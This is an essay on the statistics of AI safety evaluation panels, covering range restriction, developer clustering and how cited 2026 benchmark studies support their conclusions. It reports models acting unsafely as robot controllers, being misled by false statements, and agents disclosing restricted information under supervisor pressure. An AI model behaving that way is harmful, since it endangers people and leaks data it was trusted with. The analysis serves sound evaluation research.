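The correlation between safety and capability will usually be weaker among frontier models alone than in a panel that includes smaller models, even if the underlying relationship is the same. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Suppose safer behaviour goes with higher capability across a wide panel, with a correlation of 0.70. Capability then accounts for 49% of the variance in safety, and other influences account for the remaining 51%. In a panel of similar models, capability varies less, but the other influences vary as much as before, so capability accounts for a smaller share. If k is the spread of capability in the narrow panel divided by the spread in the wide one, the new correlation is

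r_narrow = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With r = 0.70 and k = 0.4, this gives 0.28/0.767, or 0.37.

| Capability spread, compared with the wide panel | Correlation | Models needed to detect it with 80% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 14 |
| 70% | 0.57 | 22 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 57 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 210 |

The formula assumes that the relationship between capability and safety is a straight line, that the scatter around the line is the same at every level of capability, and that the researcher selected models by capability alone. If safety stops improving above some level of capability, the correlation among frontier models will be even lower than the formula predicts.

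Two studies can therefore report correlations of 0.70 and 0.37 without disagreeing. The slope is easier to compare because its expected value is the same in wide and narrow panels. In the invented panel, a correlation of 0.70 would mean that the unsafe rate is 7 points lower for each standard deviation of capability, using the wide panel's standard deviation. With ten models, the standard error of that slope is about 2.4 points in a wide panel and about 6 points in a narrow one. A panel of ten frontier models is usually too small to show whether the relationship holds at the frontier.

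Wide panels include old and small models, which usually differ from new ones in much more than capability, so the correlation becomes stronger but harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, which found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. That could mean capable models are safer, the benchmarks partly measure capability, or safety training improved over the same years.

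Narrow panels also make it harder to tell models apart. Anand's study of AI graders covered 14 models of very different ages, and Anand repeated the analysis with only ten current frontier models. The share of score variance due to differences between systems changed as follows.

| Items from | All systems | Ten frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A set chosen to separate systems | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 2.8% |
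| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 15.7% |

On three of the four sets, the frontier-only share was between 1.9% and 4.2%. Anand describes this as a collapse in the power to separate models, but that fits only the first set well. The share on AlpacaEval 2 was already about 4% with all the systems, and the share on MT-Bench fell by a little over a third. The items in the first set were chosen because they separated a small trial group of systems, but that ability largely didn't carry over to frontier models. The share on Arena-Hard fell only a little, so a narrow range of models doesn't always make a test useless.

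Anand estimates that one grader would put two neighbouring systems in the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance, and that three graders would hardly do better. The neighbours' true scores differed by about 0.01 points on a five-point scale, so their order would not matter for most purposes.

### One published table under two definitions

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) is the study mentioned earlier in which an overall test found differences among the models (p = .04). It tested twenty models from ten developers on the same 226 prompts in ten areas of safety. Average safety scores ranged from 52.4% for Cohere's Command R to 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, a small-tier model. Contreras does not report the group gaps below, which are calculated here from these scores.

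If frontier models are defined by tier, they are each developer's top model in the panel, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, and the panel has ten frontier models and ten smaller ones. If they are defined by date, they are the eleven models released in 2025, and the other nine are older. Seven of the twenty models change groups between the two definitions. For example, GPT-4.1 Nano is a smaller model by tier and a frontier model by date.

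| | Frontier by tier | Frontier by date |
|---|---|---|
| Group gap (positive if frontier models are safer) | −1.8 | 7.9 |
| 95% margin, treating models as independent | ±9.9 | ±9.2 |
| 95% margin, treating developers as clusters | About ±4 | About ±13 |
| Gap with any one model left out | −4.2 to −0.3 | 5.8 to 10.1 |
| Gap with any one developer left out | About −3 to −1 | About 4 to 10 |

Classifying models by tier makes the frontier models look slightly less safe than the smaller ones, while classifying them by date makes them look clearly safer. If a model has to meet both conditions to count as frontier, the gap is 4.6 percentage points in favour of the frontier models. None of these gaps is statistically significant, but a study that reported only one of them could suggest that frontier models are safer or less safe, depending on which it reported.

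About 95% of the variance among the twenty scores lies between developers. If models were assigned to developers at random, about half of it would. For the eight developers with more than one model, the correlation between the top model's score and the average of the others is about 0.9. The invented panel assumed 0.6, and with only eight developers, the true value could be that low. The twenty models therefore provide about as much information on average safety as ten independent ones.

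This dependence has opposite effects on the two gaps. Most developers supplied both a top model and a smaller one, so differences in general safety between developers largely cancel out in the tier comparison. They do not cancel out in the date comparison, because five developers supplied only newer models and three supplied only older ones. Much of the 7.9-point date gap therefore reflects differences between one group of developers, including OpenAI and Google, and another made up of Cohere, AI21 Labs and Mistral. Leaving out Cohere alone reduces the gap to about 4 points.

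Comparing each top model with the same developer's other models gives the most precise answer. The top model was safer at four of the eight developers and less safe at the other four. On average it was 1.4 points safer, with a margin of about ±4 points. The tier gap in the table has the opposite sign because DeepSeek and xAI, which scored below average, each supplied only a top model, while OpenAI and Amazon, which scored above average, each supplied two smaller ones. The within-developer result makes it unlikely that top-tier models have a large safety advantage, such as 10 points, for similar developers and prompts.

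The leave-one-out ranges are not confidence intervals, because the calculations share most of their models. Removing any one model left the sign of each gap unchanged, but changing the definition of "frontier" reversed it.

Whether a model's weights are public separates high scores from low ones better than tier or date does. All seven open-weight models scored below all thirteen closed ones, and the averages differ by about 17 points. But the open models come from only four developers and the closed ones from six, and a pattern noticed after the scores are known needs a test on new data. The pattern does not hold in the Future of Life Institute's scores, which cover eight mostly newer models on another benchmark. Alibaba's open Qwen3 scored higher there than Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the closed Grok-4 scored lowest.

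Contreras also compared the models pair by pair and found no significant differences after correcting for multiple comparisons, not even between the highest and lowest scores, which were 34 points apart. Contreras attributes this to having only ten scores per model, one for each area of safety, but the statistical method probably mattered more. The areas differed greatly in difficulty, with average safety scores ranging from 24.3% on privacy and impersonation to 95.7% on misinformation, and the test treated those differences as random error. They can be removed from the comparison because every model faced the same areas. Based on the published averages and test results, removing them raises the F statistic for differences between models from 1.68 to about 6.5. A difference of about 21 points would then be significant after the same correction, so Command R would differ significantly from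 each of the ten highest-scoring models.

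## What published safety panels report and what their designs support

Contreras's twenty scores supported different conclusions under different definitions of "frontier". In published panels, researchers can also go wrong by calculating an interval over items and then stating a conclusion about models. Seven studies from 2026 show how closely the interval and the conclusion can match. These studies were hand-picked and vary in design, so they can't show how common any practice is.

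*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models instructions that sounded harmless but would cause harm in context, such as putting away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed one safety-relevant fact at a time and compared how the change affected a model's verdict about an action and its choice to take that action. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents in simulated workplaces with pushy supervisors, careless colleagues or hostile memories. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) sent models unethical workplace requests in five languages, and *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) graded responses to harmful prompts with a separate rubric for each prompt. *MisleadQA* tested whether misleading text pulls models away from answers they would otherwise get right, and Ulurmak and Kurban audited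 public evidence.

| Study | Models | Items | Responses per item | Redrawn for the intervals | Reach of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt | 6 | 11 tasks in 6 settings | 10 per setting | Tasks | Text evaluations in general |
| Ulurmak and Kurban | 10 | Public scores only | – | Nothing; models are the observations | These ten models |
| *MisleadQA* | 6 | 959 questions from 489 sources | 1 per condition | Sources | Six open-weight models, with general advice |
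| Chen and colleagues | 6 | 300 matched pairs | 3 or 8 per condition | Pairs; templates as a check | Safety judgments and actions in general |
| Li and colleagues | 11 | 3,489 prompts | – | – | Partly "models" in general |
| Luo and colleagues | 6 | 210 tasks in 16 configurations | – | – | AI agents in general |
| Bonás and colleagues | 30 | 108 scenarios in 60 versions | 1 per version | Nothing; the language test counts each model once | Differences between languages across models |

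A dash marks something that does not apply or does not accompany the headline results.

### Eleven tasks and six models

Alt presented each task in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. Across all six models, the unsafe rate rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator. Each model ran each task ten times per setting, but the objects were in the same places every time, so the ten runs differ only because of randomness in the model's responses. Results varied greatly between tasks. Models put a knife in a toy box in 4 of 240 runs when they gave a single answer and in 69 of 120 when they controlled the robot step by step. A task about clearing away chemicals rarely went wrong in any setting.

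Alt therefore treats the task as the unit and bootstraps the eleven tasks to get intervals. As a check, it also reports t-intervals computed from the eleven per-task differences between settings. The two methods lead to different conclusions for one result. When models had to write a plan of robot commands instead of describing what to do in a pictured scene, the unsafe rate rose by 7.9 points. The bootstrap interval runs from 1.1 to 14.4 points and the t-interval from −0.1 to 15.8, so only the bootstrap interval excludes zero. Alt follows the more cautious t-interval and treats the difference as unresolved.

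The t-interval is 1.2 times as wide as the bootstrap interval, which matches how much too narrow a bootstrap interval is expected to be with only eleven clusters. An exact test that flips the signs of the task differences gives a p-value of 0.062, consistent with the t-interval.

As Alt says, both intervals are conditional on the six models tested, so they don't account for variation across models. The published counts for each model show how much this matters for the rise from chat to simulator.

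| What counts as one observation | Estimated rise | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 32.9 | ±4.7 |
| Each task, bootstrap | 32.9 | ±10.2 |
| Each task, t-interval | 34.5 | ±13.2 |
| Each model, t-interval | 31.5 | ±39.7 |

When each model counts as one observation, the interval runs from about −8 to 71 points, which includes zero. More runs would not narrow it. Gringras's estimate was likewise almost unconstrained despite 60,112 responses, because it was based on only five models.

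The margin is so wide because the results differed sharply between open-weight and closed models. The unsafe rate rose by 78 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 68 for Kimi K3 and 48 for Qwen3.8-27B, the three open-weight models, but changed by less than 4 points for each of the three closed models. The average therefore depends on the mix of open and closed models in the panel. If each model changed by its group's average, a panel of one open and five closed models would show an average rise of about 9 points, and a panel of five open and one closed would show about 54.

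Alt suggests that the developers of the closed models may have covered agentic tasks more broadly in safety training. Comparing three open models with three closed ones can't establish a general difference between the two types, since even complete separation between the groups gives a permutation p-value of 0.10. Two of the closed models also come from the same developer, OpenAI. The study doesn't show that closed models are unaffected by the change of setting either, because the t-interval for their average change runs from −14 to 22 points.

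The paper concludes that text evaluations do not predict how the same models behave as robot controllers. Its design supports the more precise claim that, on tasks like these eleven, the three open-weight models act unsafely about 65 percentage points more often in the simulator than in chat (t-interval 48 to 82). It also supports the claim that a low unsafe rate in chat does not guarantee a low one in robot control.

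One clear counterexample is enough to support the last part, even though it is a general claim. DeepSeek acted unsafely in 2 of 110 runs in chat and in 88 of 110 in the simulator, and the 88 unsafe simulator runs must come from at least nine of the eleven tasks. Estimating how many models behave like DeepSeek would take a larger panel.

### One unusual model, and the temptation to read off size

*MisleadQA* pairs each question with two misleading statements that point to the same wrong answer. One is true but concerns another year, place or entity, and the other is false. On questions that a model could answer unaided, the true statement led it to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time on average, with an interval from 26.8% to 31.8%. That interval comes from resampling 489 sources, each a group of questions such as those about one state's minimum wage, while keeping the six models fixed.

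The average depends on the choice of models far more than the interval reflects. OLMo-2-13B chose the wrong answer 73% of the time, while the other five models did so between 16% and 26% of the time. Without OLMo, the average falls to 20.6%, well outside the interval. If the six models are treated as a sample from a wider population, the margin is about ±23 points instead of ±2.5. The paper reports the average without OLMo next to the main result, so readers can see how much that model changes it.

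The evidence for a difference between true and false statements is stronger. False statements misled all six models more often than true ones did, by an average of 46 points, with a margin of ±23 when the models are treated as the sample. But three of the six models belong to the Qwen3 family. When the four model families are treated as the sample instead, the estimate is 43 points with a margin of ±42, so the interval barely excludes zero.

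Even with the models fixed, the width of the interval depends on how the researchers group the items. *MisleadQA* also merges sources that share documents or wrong answers, which leaves 132 groups and puts all 400 minimum-wage questions in one group. The 97.5% interval for the 46-point difference then more than triples in width, from 42–50 to 30–57, but the conclusion still holds.

False statements misled the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters 64% of the time, the one with 14 billion 71%, and the one with 32 billion 85%. The paper draws no conclusion about size, and its design would not support one. Even if size had no effect, the rates of three models would rise or fall steadily with size one time in three. Each rate also covers a different set of questions, because the models knew different answers. In addition, only the largest of the three ran with compressed weights.

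Readers might also look for a relationship between size and safety in the panel of Li and colleagues, whose 11 models range from 8 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. On the 2,401 main prompts, unsafe rates ranged from 2% to 33%. If the prompts are independent, the margin of error for each rate is at most about ±2 points, so the safest and least safe models clearly differ on prompts like these. But a relationship with size would rest on only 11 data points from eight developers, and the correlation would have to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant.

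Li and colleagues make no claim about size in their headline findings, but they report that models are generally less safe in Chinese and in longer conversations. Each model is compared with itself, so readers would need the results for each model to see how consistent those effects are. Li and colleagues also report that eight of the 11 models had unsafe rates above 40% on a harder set of prompts. If the 11 were independent draws from a population of models, the share of that population above 40% could be anywhere from 39% to 94%.

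### Studies that count each model once

Ulurmak and Kurban avoid general claims and call all the results from their ten models descriptive and hypothesis-generating. They expected capability and resistance to attacks to diverge, and state that a consistently strong positive correlation would count against this. Their interval for the correlation reaches 0.75, so the audit can't rule out such a correlation.

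Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that a future study set a target for precision before choosing its models. For a correlation near the observed 0.23, a margin of about ±0.2 would require roughly 90 models. They also ask for a common protocol, because adding models would not correct for the different attacks, graders and numbers of attempts that developers and outside evaluators used to produce the public scores. The largest gap they found between open and closed models was in a governance and disclosure score they devised, and they warn against reading it as a gap in safe behaviour.

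Bonás and colleagues tested 30 models, enough to treat each model as one observation in a statistical test. They subtracted each model's rate of harmful actions in English from its rate in another language and used a rank-based test to check whether the differences tended to be positive. When the instructions told models to refuse unethical requests, 14 models acted harmfully more often in Hindi than in English, four did so less often and 12 had the same rate in both languages. The p-value was 0.006 after correction for four language comparisons.

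Counting each model once keeps a single extreme model from determining the result. Llama-3.1-8B acted harmfully on 1.2% of the English requests and 40.2% of the Hindi ones. That model alone adds 1.3 percentage points to the average difference between the languages, which is large compared with the panel's overall harmful-action rate of 2.8%.

The test treats the scenarios as fixed, so its p-values don't account for the choice of scenarios. Bonás and colleagues report that, with neutral instructions, the difference between Hindi and English had a p-value of 0.035, which rose to 0.081 when they kept only the 102 scenarios with complete data. They describe the language gap as not uniformly supported. A language model translated all the scenarios from Portuguese, and no bilingual reviewers checked the translations systematically. If the Hindi wording made some requests seem less harmful, it would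 affect the results for all 30 models, and adding more models would not reveal the error.

The same paper reports that expensive models had lower median rates of harmful actions, with exceptions at both ends of the price range. This comparison is weaker than the one between languages. Each model belongs to only one price tier, so differences between developers do not cancel out.

### Why panels stay small

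Each test in Bonás and colleagues' study was a short session with at most five rounds of tool use, which makes it practical to test 30 models. Other designs require much more testing per model. Alt needed about 1,900 runs for each model, a third of which involved a robot and allowed up to 40 commands per run. Luo and colleagues tested each model on 3,360 combinations of task and workplace, each with a simulated user and often several other agents.

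A researcher can still test more models in fewer conditions. If every combination of model and configuration takes the same effort, testing six models in all 16 workplace configurations takes about as much effort as testing 13 models in the seven simplest. Those seven are enough to estimate the effect of each pressure on its own. They would leave out the combined pressures, which are a main interest of the study, so the researcher could test a few models in all 16 configurations and the rest in only the seven.

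Access also limits the choice of models. *MisleadQA* made models choose the most probable answer letter, which requires control over how the model generates text. Li and colleagues ran only models with published weights, so no provider's filter could block a response before grading. In Alt's study, a provider's filter blocked Claude Fable 5.2's first answer in 32 runs, and Alt counted these as refusals. Alt also notes that developers may change or withdraw closed models, which would make the results hard to repeat.

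The need for checking by hand justifies a small number of items better than a small number of models. Luo and colleagues wrote and cross-reviewed all 210 tasks by hand, and six annotators checked a sample of 150 questions for *MisleadQA*. Adding a model does not mean repeating this work, but it does bring new answers, which the grader may misjudge. Alt labelled 50 of 12,658 machine-graded answers and agreed with 48 of the verdicts, but only three of the 50 verdicts were "unsafe", so the check is weak evidence of how often such verdicts are right. Reading a few dozen answers from every added model would take real work.

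### What agreement of all the models establishes

A small panel can give strong evidence when every model shows the same effect. If a share p of all models shows the effect, ten models drawn independently will all show it with probability p¹⁰. This probability is 5% when p is about 0.74, so if all ten show it, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share is about 74%. For a panel of n models that all show the effect, the bound is 0.05^(1/n).

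| Models, all showing the effect | Lower bound on the share |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

If all ten models in the invented panel became less safe under some condition, the effect would be common among models of that kind, although up to a quarter of them might not show it.

The bound assumes that the models are independent draws, and it is lower when they are related. If the ten models came from five developers and carried as much information as 6.3 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the bound would fall to roughly 62%. The bound also assumes that the study measured the direction of the effect correctly in every model. Adding test items makes this more likely, especially when the effect is small.

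The same reasoning applies to tasks. The pooled unsafe rate rose in all eleven of Alt's tasks, which gives a lower bound of 76% on the share of similar tasks with a rise, provided the models stay the same. The unsafe rate also rose in all three open-weight models, but three models give a lower bound of only 37% on the share of similar models with a rise.

Agreement among all the models on an effect's direction doesn't show how large the effect is, so the average effect needs its own interval. Chen and colleagues wrote 300 pairs of situations that differ in one fact, such as whether a policy permits an upload. They measured how much that fact changed a model's verdict on an action and its choice to take the action. The fact changed the choice less than the verdict in all six models. For GLM-4.7-Flash, it raised the share of verdicts against the action by 59 percentage points but lowered the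 share of runs in which the model took the action by only 2.

The paper's intervals come from resampling the pairs and, as a check, 43 families of templates, but never the models. The main result still holds when the models are the units of analysis. Across the six models, the gap between the two effects ranged from 16 to 57 points, averaging 35 ± 14. The design therefore supports the conclusion that, in models like these six, a safety-relevant fact changes the first action less than it changes the verdict, by roughly 21 to 50 points on average, and that most such models probably show the gap.

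Alt's study also had six models, but its margin of error with models as the unit of analysis was ±40 points. The effect varied much more between those models, with a standard deviation of 38 points compared with 14 in Chen and colleagues' study. Whether six models are enough to estimate an average effect therefore depends on how much the effect varies between models.

The more detailed findings of Chen and colleagues have less support. They ranked 24 combinations of model and type of fact by effect on verdicts and by effect on actions, and the two rankings matched only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The 24 combinations come from only six models and four types of fact, and redrawing the pairs does not show how the correlation would change with other models or types of fact.

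Luo and colleagues also found that pressure from supervisors, colleagues or memories raised the rates of unsafe behaviour by 21 to 48 points, with increases in all six models. This is good evidence that such pressure often matters. Less expectedly, agents disclosed restricted information less often with three harmful influences (50.3% of cases) than with two (60.1%). The rate with none was 16.5%. The paper reports agreement across models for the separate influences, but not for the fall from two to three. If the fall appeared in all six models, it would have the same 61% lower bound, but an average can also fall because one or two models changed sharply.
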